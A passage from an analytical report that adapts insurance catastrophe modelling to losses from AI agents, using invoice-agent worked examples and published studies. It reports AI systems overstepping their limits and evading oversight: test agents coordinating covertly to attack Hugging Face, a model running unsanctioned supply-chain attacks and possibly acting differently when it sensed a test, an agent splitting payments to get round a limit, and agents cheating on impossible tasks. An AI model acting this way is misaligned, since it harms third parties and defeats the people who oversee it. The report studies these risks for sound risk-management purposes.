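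The invoice agent shows the same pattern in dollars. Each firm has a 12% chance a year of being in the path of a faulty update (0.2 updates times 60%). If the firms ran unrelated software with the same 12% risk, about 120 of them would suffer a loss each year, and their total loss would be between roughly $1.1 million and $1.7 million in 19 years out of 20. With one shared agent, the firms lose nothing in about four years out of five and $7 million in most of the others. The average annual loss is $1.4 million in both cases.

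### What insurers can see of shared models

In 2026 CyberCube, a cyber risk modelling firm that sells catastrophe models to insurers, published *AI Catastrophe Risk*, which describes how AI models have become single points of failure, components whose breakdown stops everything that depends on them. According to Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum, who wrote the report, thousands of organisations now depend on a handful of foundation models (large general-purpose models on which other firms build products) and the software around them. One of their six families of AI loss events covers failures in this supply chain, such as an outage, a flawed model version or a poisoned data source. They warn that such an event could affect every user of a model at once.

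*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) reports that three providers account for over 80% of deployments. It also distinguishes single points of failure from two other reasons why losses might occur together. One is an outside trigger, such as a court ruling that makes many firms liable for their agents' errors on the same day. The other is a chain of interactions among agents, which needs separate treatment because the event's footprint grows as it unfolds.

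The 80% figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Trout and colleagues say that nobody systematically tracks the share of agents that rely on the same three providers. Market share also overstates how much of the market most faults affect, since each provider runs several families of models that fail in different ways, and most application developers keep a backup with another provider.

Backups help more when a model goes offline than when it keeps responding but gives worse answers. A firm notices an outage and can switch, but it gets no such signal when answers get worse. In 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o to be more agreeable, and many users found that it flattered them and reinforced their delusions. OpenAI withdrew the update a week later, as Trout and colleagues recount. A backup provider would have done little for a firm that hadn't noticed the change during that week.

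Even a perfect count of users would not measure exposure. Laux and colleagues explain that an insurer can scan a company's systems from outside and learn that it uses Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but cannot easily learn from the scan what the company uses it for. One customer might use Claude to draft marketing emails and another to approve payments. Counting both as users gives some idea of the possible footprint but almost no information about the value at stake.

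Insurers can send questionnaires asking how widely a company has deployed AI, which other systems it has connected, and whether the AI assists employees or replaces them. Laux and colleagues expect even well-intentioned answers to be wrong or incomplete, and AI use changes too fast for a yearly questionnaire to stay accurate. They recommend more frequent observation from inside the company, with its consent. CyberCube could gain from selling such data, but the gap it describes is real. Property insurers had a milder version of this problem when they knew a building's region but not its coordinates.

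Insurers also lack a measure of how strong a shared failure is. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, point out that hurricane losses increase with something physical and measurable, while a foundation model's failure has "no obvious severity scale". They compared 55 kinds of AI threat with the public descriptions of 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found none that covered the combined losses one model failure could cause across many insurers' customers. The missing scale is part of the reason. A catastrophe bond, for example, often pays out when a measurement such as wind speed passes a set level, but for model failures nobody has agreed on a measurement that tracks the insured loss.

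Leung and colleagues go further and claim that an upstream failure would simultaneously affect every firm that had deployed the model. This is true of a complete outage, but one of their examples is an update that makes a model invent facts in response to a specific class of prompts, which would only affect firms whose work involves such prompts. A model's customer list is therefore an upper limit on the footprint, and a modeller who uses it for every fault will overstate how many firms the smaller faults reach.

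### Many agents, one victim

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, all meant to work in isolation. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), roughly 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and about 700 joined the attack. METR, which evaluates AI models, had access to OpenAI's records for the investigation.

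The breadth here was at the source, because hundreds of agents converged on one firm. A faulty update, by contrast, spreads from one origin to hundreds of firms. A modeller who counted each of the 700 agents as a separate event and gave each event the full loss would overstate the damage by a factor of 700. This was one event, and its intensity depended on the number of agents. METR found that the agents together reached milestones they could not have reached alone, partly because some of them risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

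The number of agents running is a poor measure of the size of the source. Of the tens of thousands that OpenAI launched, at most a few percent took part in the attack. The size of the source depended on how many agents could find each other and chose to join in. That number depends partly on the model's disposition and partly on its access to shared systems.

According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's own technical report describes how its agents also accessed third-party environments other than Hugging Face's. A fuller model would probably count Hugging Face as the main victim and include several smaller cases. The agents could reach these third parties whether or not they were OpenAI customers, so a customer list would be the wrong place to look for exposure, though it is a fair starting point when the hazard is a faulty update.

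Laux and colleagues describe a contrasting case from 2026, in which a criminal used AI tools to break into more than 600 firewall devices in at least 55 countries. The tools helped one attacker search widely, and the devices all had weak passwords. The attack reached many organisations because they shared this weakness, and it would have reached just as many if none of them had used AI themselves.

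### When the exposed pass the harm on

In the storm model, adding a house to a street doesn't change the wind at the other houses, so the same storms can be reused with a new list of buildings.

A wildfire breaks this rule, because a burning house gives off heat and embers that can set fire to the one next door. Imagine three houses in a row, each worth $400,000, and a fire that always destroys the first. Each burning house then has a 50% chance of igniting the next, and any house that catches fire is a total loss. The expected loss is

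$$\$400{,}000 \times (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = \$700{,}000$$

If the owner of the middle house fits a fire-resistant roof that cuts its chance of catching fire from 50% to 10%, the expected loss falls to

$$\$400{,}000 \times (1 + 0.1 + 0.05) = \$460{,}000$$

The roof saves $240,000, with $160,000 at the middle house and $80,000 at the third, whose owner did nothing. A model with a fixed map of fire intensity would miss the $80,000. The roof makes the middle house harder to burn and reduces how much fire reaches its neighbour. Counting both effects is correct here because they reduce losses at two different houses.

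The modeller therefore has to calculate the footprint from the list of houses instead of reading it from a file. The value of each house can stay in the exposure data, but the hazard part of the model also needs each house's location and flammability. Whenever the list changes, the modeller has to rerun the fire simulations.

Repair costs create another kind of feedback. After a large disaster, thousands of owners want the same builders and materials, and prices rise. Catastrophe modellers call this demand surge. It raises losses without changing the strength of the wind, the number of houses in its path or the weakness of their roofs, so it doesn't belong to any of the three components. The simplest treatment is a separate multiplier that depends on the total damage from the event. A modeller should first check which claims the damage curves were fitted to, because claims from a very large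 hurricane already include the higher prices, and the multiplier would then count the surge twice.

Demand surge can also make a shared model raise the average loss. Suppose each of the 1,000 failing firms above needs $1 million of repairs. If an average of ten firms fail independently each year, repairs cost an average of $10 million a year. If a common fault instead makes all 1,000 fail at once, once a century, they compete for the same specialists and repairs might cost 30% more. The total is then $1.3 billion a century, or an average of $13 million a year. The invoice firms' average loss could also rise if 600 of them asked the same few banks to trace their payments in one week and the banks recovered less for each.

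### Contact rate and transmission probability

Epidemiologists have long dealt with harm that spreads through the people exposed to it. *Environmental Determinants of Infectious Disease* gives the example of cholera, where contaminated water makes people ill and they then contaminate more water. A person's risk therefore depends both on how much of the water they drink and on the health of everyone else who uses the same source.

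Researchers call such outcomes "dependent happenings". In *Causal inference in infectious diseases*, the epidemiologists Halloran and Struchiner worked out what this dependence means for studies of cause and effect. A vaccine, like the fire-resistant roof, can directly affect the person who receives it and indirectly affect others. It can make people less susceptible to infection, or make those who do catch the disease less infectious. Counting cases only among the vaccinated will miss much of the benefit.

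Their remedy is to measure the transmission probability, the chance that a contact with an infected person leads to infection. A person's overall chance of falling ill also depends on how many contacts they have and how many of those are infected. A nurse and a hermit might be equally likely to catch a disease from a given infected contact, but the nurse will be ill more often.

*Assessing respiratory epidemic potential in French hospitals* keeps these factors apart. The researchers used data from sensors that people carried to estimate how many contacts people had per hour in each ward and how many hours a day they spent there. They calculated the probability of infection per contact separately, assuming that it rises with the length of the contact. From these estimates, they predicted how many people one patient with Covid-19 would infect in a day if nobody was immune. A hospital could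 use the same method to compare a measure that reduces contacts, such as fewer people on the ward, with one that makes each contact safer, such as masks.

The pattern of contacts matters as well as their number. *Sensitivity of Household Transmission to Household Contact Structure and Size* simulates epidemics in two cities to compare households where one caregiver looks after the sick with households where everyone keeps mixing. The model uses a single number for the rate of transmission per unit of contact time, so the researchers can hold it constant while they change who meets whom. They expected everyone's chance of infection to be lower with a single caregiver, because people would have less contact with infectious relatives.

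The same division would suit AI agents that exchange messages. A compromised agent might pass a malicious instruction to other firms' agents, and some of those agents would follow it and pass it on. The contact rate is the number of agents that read the compromised agent's messages before somebody shuts it down. The transmission probability is the share of those readers that follow the instruction.

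Suppose 2,000 firms trade with each other and half of them use agents. Each compromised agent reaches 20 others, and 4% of these adopt the instruction. Each compromised agent therefore compromises 0.8 others on average, and the chain dies out after about

$$\frac{1}{1 - 0.8} = 5 \text{ agents}$$

If the other half of the firms adopt agents too, each compromised agent reaches 40 others instead of 20. It still has a 4% chance of compromising each one, so it compromises 1.6 on average. The chain still dies out early about a third of the time. Otherwise it grows until it runs short of new targets, by which point it has reached roughly 1,300 of the 2,000 firms, assuming any firm is equally likely to contact any other. Doubling deployment therefore increases the typical outbreak from a handful of firms to more than half of them.

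A model with a fixed footprint could not produce that jump. If its makers had seen a few outbreaks of about five firms in the first period, they would probably have predicted about ten for the second.

Both factors belong in the footprint calculation because they determine which firms the instruction reaches. An agent that easily adopts bad instructions is "susceptible" in the epidemiologist's sense, but, as with the manipulated chatbot, this susceptibility is different from the vulnerability of the firm that loses the money.

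Separating the two factors also helps in choosing a remedy. A vendor could lower the figure from 1.6 to 0.8 by training the agents to ignore half of the instructions they now adopt, or the firms could do it by letting each agent talk to half as many others (limits on access come up again under autonomy). The two remedies have a similar effect on the outbreak but place the burden on different parties.

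The two factors are hard to tell apart using only a list of incidents. If agents from one vendor are compromised twice as often as those from another, they might be easier to manipulate or just have more contact with compromised agents. *A compelling demonstration of why traditional statistical regression models cannot be used* uses simulated epidemics to show this problem. The researchers set the transmission rates within and between groups, but ordinary regression on the resulting case counts could not identify the true risk factors, because infections in each group depend on infections in the others. Dividing incidents by usage, which the section on misattribution examines, does not fix this.

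### Evidence of spread between agents

Researchers have built instructions that copy themselves from one AI agent to the next, but up to 2026 these had worked only in demonstrations. Trout and colleagues report that no such attack had persisted or caused a major loss. They attribute this partly to how quickly developers patch and replace their systems, which leaves an attack little time to spread. This protection may not last, because the number of agents in contact with each other is also growing.

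The Hugging Face incident is the best evidence so far of agents influencing each other outside a demonstration, although no outsider had planted an instruction. Within a few hours of the first message on the agents' shared board, more than 50 agents had joined. One agent acted as coordinator and assigned work to others, which often passed parts of it on. METR found that nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had received assignments that originated with this coordinator.

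The figure of nine out of 30 shows that instructions can spread widely among agents, but it isn't a transmission probability. Calculating one would require knowing how many agents read an assignment and ignored it. The agents also shared a motive. According to METR, those that looked for ways to cheat had usually received an impossible task, so some would probably have misbehaved without any contact with other agents.

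Studies of infection within households face the same difficulty. *Pairwise Accelerated Failure Time Regression Models for Infectious Disease Transmission* criticises the standard analyses for attributing every later case in a household to the first one, although some people catch the disease from later cases or outside the home. Attributing all 700 attackers to the first agent that posted a message would be a similar mistake. The impossible tasks were a shared fault that limits on communication would not have removed, whereas the coordination depended on contact between agents.

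Separating the two for agents in ordinary use would require data that hardly anyone collects. Trout and colleagues want insurers to map which agents interact and how much traffic passes between them, which would give a contact rate. They estimate that no more than 50 people worldwide work full-time on failures among multiple agents. Until somebody measures the contacts, a modeller can run the calculation above with a range of values, but the results will probably change sharply where each compromised agent compromises about one other.

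## Autonomy

When a firm gives an AI agent "more autonomy", it may have switched to a model that can carry out longer tasks without help, given the agent permission to do more, or removed the person who used to check its work or reverse its mistakes. These changes affect a loss in different ways, so the model's ability belongs under hazard, the permissions under exposure, and the lack of a check under vulnerability.

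Other researchers have made similar distinctions. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) says that the complexity of the goals an agent can pursue depends mostly on its model, while the set of actions it can take depends on its tools. It reserves the word "autonomy" for how people configure the system. For example, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask before every step or complete many steps from one request, depending on its settings. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) also separates autonomy from capability and tools. In its example, an agent with only a calculator runs all day unsupervised, while another with many tools keeps asking its user for feedback.

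Neither work assigns the parts to hazard, exposure and vulnerability. There are good objections to all three assignments, but the example of the invoice agent shows why some division is necessary.

### Two ways to give the invoice agent more autonomy

In the running case, a faulty update reaches 600 firms and costs them $7 million. If the 200 firms with a human check drop that check, they fail to recover 75% of their misdirected money, like the other 400, and the total loss rises to $9 million. If the 200 firms keep the check but all 600 let the agent move twice as much money, the loss is $14 million. If both changes happen, it is $18 million.

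| Change | Value routed | Misdirected (2%) | Loss per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $600m | $12m | $7m |
| Human checks removed | $600m | $12m | $9m |
| Value doubled | $1,200m | $24m | $14m |
| Both | $1,200m | $24m | $18m |

Separately, the two changes add $2 million and $7 million, so we would expect a total of $16 million with both. The other $2 million is what the checks would have saved on the extra money.

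If an autonomy score rose by one point for either change, it would be the same for the $9 million loss and the $14 million loss. It also would not show which remedy would work. Restoring the checks would save $2 million in the first case but nothing in the second, where the firms never removed them.

### Ability as part of the hazard

A model's ability affects which harmful events it can cause, how often they happen and how strong they are. Longer tasks leave more room for mistakes. If each step has an independent 1% chance of going wrong, a ten-step task has about a 10% chance of containing an error, and a 100-step task about 63%. Feng and colleagues warn that small errors can also compound when nobody intervenes.

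A model's ability enters the calculation as part of the hazard. More capable models make fewer mistakes, so greater ability can lower the hazard as well as raise it. If the chance of an error at each step fell to 0.1%, the 100-step task would be about as safe as the ten-step task was at the original error rate. If a better model halved the share of money that the invoice agent misdirects, the loss would fall from $7 million to $3.5 million.

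Which effect is larger depends on whether reliability keeps up with the length of the tasks. Trout and colleagues report that it hasn't so far, because agents' capabilities are improving faster than their consistency and robustness.

An agent's ability can also serve partly as a check on its actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of how people use its Claude models, found that Claude Code asks for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. If the invoice agent stopped to ask about doubtful invoices, it would order fewer wrong payments, which would lower the hazard's intensity. The quality of the answers it received would depend on the firm, and so would come under vulnerability.

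### Permissions as part of the exposure

An agent with permission to pay invoices can spend a firm's money, and a higher payment limit lets it spend more. Raising the limit doesn't necessarily change how often the vendor ships a faulty update, what share of the money is misdirected, or how much of the misdirected money the firm recovers.

Granting an agent a permission for the first time is harder to classify. It can be seen as changing the hazard, because it makes a new kind of event possible. An agent that cannot make payments, for example, cannot send one to the wrong account. Stein gives real examples of agents that deleted live databases and exposed patient records, which they could do only because they had the tools.

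A modeller can separate an agent's permission to move money from the amount it can move. Granting the permission adds a new event to the catalog, with its own frequency and intensity. The amount of money the agent can move is the exposure to that event. Once the event is in the catalog, raising the limit from $1 million to $2 million changes only the exposure. Property modellers do something similar for houses with a gas supply, which can catch fire after an earthquake. The gas supply adds a fire event to the model, but the value of the house is still exposure.

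Some permissions belong under hazard because they make an existing kind of event more frequent. According to Stein, an agent that reads the open web is more likely to come across malicious instructions, although it can act on them only if it has a suitable tool. Suppose the invoice agent gains web access, and attackers use it once every ten years to cause the same loss as a faulty update. The average annual loss rises by 0.1 × $7 million, from $1.4 million to $2.1 million, while the loss per event stays the same.

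Exposure is therefore the right default category for permissions that determine how much an agent can move, spend or change, but not for permissions that give attackers a new way in. An analyst can usually tell the two apart by asking whether the permission changes the amount at stake in an event or the number of events.

### Checks as part of the vulnerability

Checks arguably belong under vulnerability because they determine how much of an agent's error becomes a lasting loss. But a person who rejects a wrong payment stops it from leaving the firm, which looks more like a levee that keeps floodwater away from a house than a house that can withstand water. A flood modeller would expect the levee to change the water depth.

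The answer depends on where the modeller measures intensity. In the running case, the firms check payments after the money has left, so it doesn't matter whether the 2% refers to the money the agent tries to send to wrong accounts or the money that goes there. If the firms had to approve payments before they were made, these amounts would differ.

Suppose a firm routes $1 million through an agent and has no check after its approver. The agent orders $20,000 sent to the wrong accounts, the approver stops half of it, and the firm loses 75% of the $10,000 that leaves, or $7,500. The intensity is 2% and the vulnerability 37.5% if both are measured at the agent's order, or 1% and 75% if both are measured at the bank. Either pair gives a loss of $7,500. An analyst who combines the 1% from the bank's records with the 37.5% from a study of the firm's controls gets $3,750, because this calculation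 counts the approver's effect twice.

It is usually more convenient to measure the hazard at the point when the agent orders a payment. This way, everything the staff do counts as part of the firm's vulnerability, and a vendor can test how often its agent orders wrong payments without knowing who works at each customer.

In practice, a person can be present without checking much. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most requests are probably harmless, so that figure alone is weak evidence that users aren't checking. Anthropic therefore also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, who each saw one clearly dangerous command among ordinary requests. They caught it 13.6% of the time. The rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

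Anthropic used these results to justify replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. It has a commercial interest in the comparison, and the testers were not protecting their own code, so they may have been less careful than real users. Even if real users caught far more of the commands, there would still be a large gap between having an approver and having an effective one. If the checks at the 200 invoice firms had become a formality, a questionnaire would still support the $7 million estimate, although the true loss would be $9 million.

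Modellers should estimate vulnerability from how many errors a check catches or reverses. A good automated check can lower vulnerability more than an inattentive person can. But if the agent's vendor also supplies the check, one faulty update could break both. Vulnerability would then depend on which event occurred, contrary to the assumption behind the loss formula, and the modeller would need to add a separate event for the joint failure.

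### One model in four deployments

Suppose a firm with $1 million of invoices tries one model in four deployments. In each, a fault makes the model choose the wrong account for 2% of the money it handles, and the firm loses 75% of any payment sent to the wrong account.

When the model only gives advice, a clerk asks it about $100,000 of difficult invoices, types in each payment and notices 80% of the wrong accounts. When the model has read access, it can also open the firm's ledger and bank statements, but the clerk still makes the payments. When the model can pay subject to approval, it handles the full $1 million, and the person who clicks "approve" notices only 20% of the wrong accounts. In the last deployment, the model pays without approval.

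| Deployment | Value handled | Wrong accounts (2%) | Share lost | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice only | $100,000 | $2,000 | 15% | $300 |
| Read access | $100,000 | $2,000 | 15% | $300, plus any loss from leaked records |
| Payment with approval | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 60% | $12,000 |
| Payment without approval | $1,000,000 | $20,000 | 75% | $15,000 |

The 2% never changes because the model is the same throughout. Permissions and reliance can both expose something of value to a fault. In the advice-only case, the model has no permission to act, but there is still exposure because the clerk relies on its advice.

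Read access leaves the payment loss at $300 but makes a new event possible, a leak of the firm's records. Here the permission changes the hazard, so the modeller would have to estimate the frequency and cost of leaks separately.

Permission to pay raises the loss from $300 to $12,000, a factor of 40. Exposure accounts for a factor of ten and vulnerability for the other factor of four, since a person who clicks "approve" is less careful than one who types in an account number. If the firm let the model prepare all the payments but had the clerk keep comparing accounts carefully, the loss would be $3,000.

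Removing the approver then raises the loss by only a quarter. Feng and colleagues make a similar point about safety tests. An agent that can earn money by itself may look more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval, but the risks are similar if the user only has to say yes.

### What the published measures capture

*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions and benchmarks, finds that levels of autonomy can be based on an agent's task performance, its role, or its user's role. A scale based on task performance measures the agent's ability, while one based on the user's role comes closer to measuring the checks on the agent.

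Feng and colleagues' scale is of the latter type. At level 1 the user is an operator who directs the work. At the next three levels the user is a collaborator, then a consultant whom the agent asks for advice, then an approver who signs off on consequential actions. At level 5 the user is an observer who can only watch or switch the agent off. The levels describe people's opportunities to check the agent, not how well they use them, although Feng and colleagues worry about "meaningless rubber stamping" at the approver level.

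The proposed test for assigning levels measures an agent's ability rather than the autonomy its design allows. An evaluator first runs the agent on a set of tasks without help, then adds more and more user involvement until it succeeds often enough. An agent that passes without help gets level 5. A very able agent whose deployer requires approval for each payment would be at level 4 by design and level 5 by test, and a reader who saw only the number would not know whether it came from the design or the test.

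The difference matters because others are already adopting the scale. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for ranking the risks of agents that companies build in-house, uses the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. By level alone, an unsupervised agent that pays invoices would rank the same as an unsupervised agent that tidies a calendar.

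Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, read the code of ten applications and scored "impact" and "oversight" separately rather than giving a single number. Impact covers the actions an agent can take and the environment it works in, which are mainly matters of permission. Oversight is mainly about checks, including how often the agent consults a person. The method does not measure ability because it does not involve running the agent or testing its model.

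A single autonomy score would hide the differences between two of the applications, GPT-Academic and AutoTx. GPT-Academic can run arbitrary code in an unrestricted environment but always consults its user, while AutoTx has only preset tools in a protected environment but never consults its user. If actions, environment and human involvement were each scored from one to three, with more points for more autonomy, both applications would score seven. The three raters agreed only weakly on how to score actions, so the exact scores are uncertain, but the two designs clearly differ.

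One of several easily confused measures in Anthropic's study of actual use is how long Claude Code works before it stops. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed around 45 seconds. A working period ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or is interrupted, so its length reflects both the agent's ability and the checks on it. It also depends on the model's speed, unlike METR's time horizons, which measure ability by how long a task would take a person.

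The rate at which users let the agent act without approval measures only the checks on the agent. It rises from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of working periods compared with 5% for new users. Some of them have probably switched from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That may work well for code, which programmers can test and undo, but it would work less well for payments that a bank cannot recall.

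Anthropic also had Claude rate nearly a million tool calls (single uses of a tool) for autonomy on a scale from 1 to 10. Cryptocurrency trading averaged 7.7 and sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6. The scale measures how independently the agent seems to be acting, so it barely reflects what the agent can access. In the same study, about 80% of tool calls came from agents with some safeguard, but a safeguard could be either restricted permissions or human approval, so this figure combines permissions with checks.

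CyberCube's catastrophe framework divides failures more simply, by who takes the final action. In what Laux and colleagues call an output generation failure, the AI gives bad information to a person, who acts on it. In an automated decision failure, the AI acts by itself. This division mostly measures whether a person stands between the AI and the harm, which is part of the check. But an AI also needs permission before it can act alone, and Laux and colleagues describe the families as grouped by the "level of privilege entrusted to the AI".

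Their examples show the limits of the division. They classify a report for the Australian government, worth about A$440,000, as an output failure. Deloitte gave a partial refund for it because GPT-4o had invented citations and a legal quotation. A person took the final action, but nobody caught the inventions in time. They classify an Air Canada chatbot's offer of a nonexistent refund, which the airline had to honour, as a decision failure. They describe the chatbot as only making an offer, but the offer still cost the airline money. For a loss estimate, it would be more useful to know what the chatbot could promise and whether anyone at the airline would notice a mistake.

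### Why the three rise together

More capable models tend to get more permissions and fewer checks because people trust them more. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. People also have a practical reason to check less as tasks get longer, since approving hundreds of steps is tedious. On Anthropic's public service for developers, people had some involvement in 87% of tool calls for the simplest tasks but 67% for complex ones.

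Permissions have grown over roughly the same period. Stein tracked public tools that connect agents to other software, and found that tools for taking action rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of published packages that let agents make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Counts of downloads and published packages don't measure how often agents use the tools or how much money they move.

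When hazard intensity, exposure and vulnerability change together, tracking only "autonomy" can hide which of them raised the loss. Suppose the invoice vendor releases a better model that misdirects 1% of the money instead of 2%. In response, the firms double the value they route through it and drop their human checks. The loss per event rises from $7 million to $1,200 million × 1% × 75%, or $9 million. The better model alone would have halved the loss, but the firms' decisions more than cancelled that benefit. Someone who tracked only "autonomy" might wrongly conclude that the better model was more dangerous.

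Property insurers keep correlated variables separate for the same reason. Expensive houses may tend to have stronger roofs, but an insurer records both value and roof type because an owner can replace the roof without buying a different house. Analysts do need to handle the correlation carefully when they combine the inputs, as discussed under double counting.

The three parts of autonomy can also change separately in practice. The longest working periods in Claude Code grew smoothly across Anthropic's model releases, which suggests that users and the product were changing too. In August 2026, Anthropic made automated review the default for individual and team subscribers but initially left it opt-in for enterprise customers. Two customers could therefore run the same model with the same tools but different checks.

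## Dispositions

Two AI models with the same abilities, permissions and checks can cause different losses if one is more inclined to do things nobody asked for. Storm models don't need to represent anything like this, because a hurricane's path and strength don't depend on how weak the roofs are or whether anyone is measuring it. An AI agent's behaviour can depend on what it encounters, including the wording of its instructions, the difficulty of its task and signs that someone is testing it.

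Past events are also a poorer guide to AI risk. Wisakanto and colleagues point out that engineered systems follow fixed physics, whereas an AI model's decision rules are opaque and can change with retraining or a new release. A storm from 1950 is still evidence about storms today, but last year's AI incidents may have come from a model that its vendor has since replaced. AI systems can also fail in ways their designers never anticipated, which makes a complete event catalog harder to compile.

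### A rate per opportunity

To put a disposition into a loss model, an analyst has to express it as a probability, the chance that a model attempts a certain action each time it has the opportunity, under stated conditions. The yearly frequency of harmful events is then

$$\lambda = \sum_{c} N_c \, p_c \, a_c \, (1 - b_c)$$

Here $c$ is a set of conditions. Permissions help determine $N_c$, the number of opportunities a year under those conditions. The disposition is $p_c$. Capability affects $a_c$, the chance that an attempt would succeed if nothing blocked it. The chance that a safeguard outside the model blocks an attempt is $b_c$.

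In a capability test, evaluators tell the model what to do, so the result mostly reflects $a_c$. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes one such test by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI switched off the safeguards on OpenAI's models and told them to take control of a simulated company network with strong defences. GPT-6 Astra and the later GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. These results are strong evidence of what the models can do, but they don't show how often the models would attack a network unprompted.

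Capability and disposition can also change separately. GPT-6.2 Astra took a median of 15.4 hours to break into the network, compared with 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. But OpenAI found that the two behaved similarly on most of its alignment evaluations, according to the safety documentation quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. Between these two releases, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of its dispositions. Eastern Eye's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release after safety tests raise concerns* quotes the company's head of safety systems as saying that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users accurately what it had done.

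Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, complain that public attempts to estimate AI risk mostly stop at measuring capability. They call capabilities proxies for hazard and argue that a capability score is an input to a risk model rather than its output.

External safeguards need their own term because they can change while the model stays the same. They include classifiers, which are programs that scan for dangerous activity and block it, and sandboxes, which isolate an agent from other computers. This term covers only safeguards that act before an event reaches the harmed party. A firm's own payment approver counts towards its vulnerability, as described in the section on autonomy.

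### The conditions behind a rate

Suppose testers give the invoice agent overdue invoices that exceed its payment limit, and in 3% of runs it gets around the limit by splitting the payment in two. Only one real invoice in 100 is both overdue and over the limit. In a million real invoices, the agent encounters 10,000 such invoices and gets around the limit about 300 times. An analyst who applied the 3% to all million invoices would predict 30,000 cases, a hundred times too many.

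The figure of 300 assumes that the agent never oversteps on ordinary invoices. If it overstepped on one ordinary invoice in 10,000, that would add 99 cases, so testers need to measure its behaviour on ordinary invoices too. They can also miss the problem by testing too few invoices. A tester who tried the agent on 1,000 randomly chosen invoices would expect only ten of the awkward kind, and would have about a 74% chance of seeing no overstep.

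AISI has measured a much more serious disposition by putting OpenAI models through a simulated security test and recording how often they attacked software outside the test's scope. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, although Eastern Eye notes that AISI used a smaller set of tests for GPT-5.5.

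These rates come from unusual conditions. AISI had switched off the classifiers that normally block such attacks. Astra often asked for permission first and received an automated reply to use its best judgement, which it sometimes treated as approval. A human supervisor might have refused. AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed, local systems, but Astra still occasionally completed attacks on simulated internet targets. AISI's main reservation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently as a result.

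The rates also count completed attacks, which depend on ability as well as disposition. If Sol attempted as many attacks as Astra but failed more often, it would have a lower completion rate even with the same disposition. But AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity more often than the older models, so ability probably doesn't explain the whole gap. A loss model would still need the attempt rate to separate $p_c$ from $a_c$.

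OpenAI reached the opposite conclusion, that Astra is better behaved than Sol. It ran both models through a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article by the software security firm Socket, reports 34 flags for serious misbehaviour for Astra and 73 for Sol, or roughly six and 13 per 10,000 tasks.

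Both results can be correct, because a disposition is a set of rates, one for each condition. A million tasks might include 100 that resemble AISI's scenario, with the rest resembling OpenAI's coding tasks. If the test rates carried over, Astra would complete about 29 supply-chain attacks and Sol about six, but Astra would receive about 630 flags on the other tasks and Sol about 1,350. Astra would cause less total harm only if an attack did less than about 31 times as much harm as a typical flagged action. A ranking of the two models by "misalignment" would hide its assumption about how harmful attacks are relative to flagged actions.

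The right denominator is often hard to find. Anthropic searched its records for cases in which Claude had reached real systems during tests, and had Claude review 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity. All four happened in tests by one outside partner, where Claude's instructions described a simulation without internet access but a misconfiguration had connected Claude to the real internet. To estimate the risk in another such test, an analyst would need to know how many runs had the same fault, because dividing by all 9.2 million transcripts gives a rate of less than one in two million and makes the risk look negligible.

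AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models in July 2026, and in ten of those runs (about 8%) an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. This rate combines all the models and does not describe any particular one. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions that AISI catalogued, and Sol took the other two. OpenAI reports that AISI had given the agents live internet access without explicitly telling them how they could use it, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. The 8% may therefore partly reflect the instructions.

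### Frequency, intensity or vulnerability

A disposition that determines whether an event happens fits naturally into event frequency. Testers can estimate the rate per opportunity, and deployers can count the opportunities. This placement also matches the treatment of the manipulated chatbot, whose 10% chance of following a hidden instruction went into the frequency of harm to customers. However, the vendor can't determine the frequency from its own tests, because the frequency also depends on how customers use the system.

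A disposition can also affect how far a model goes once an event has begun. One agent might stop after its first unauthorised payment, while another keeps going until someone intervenes. The strength of the attack on Hugging Face depended partly on how many agents were inclined to join in. Both examples support classifying disposition under intensity.

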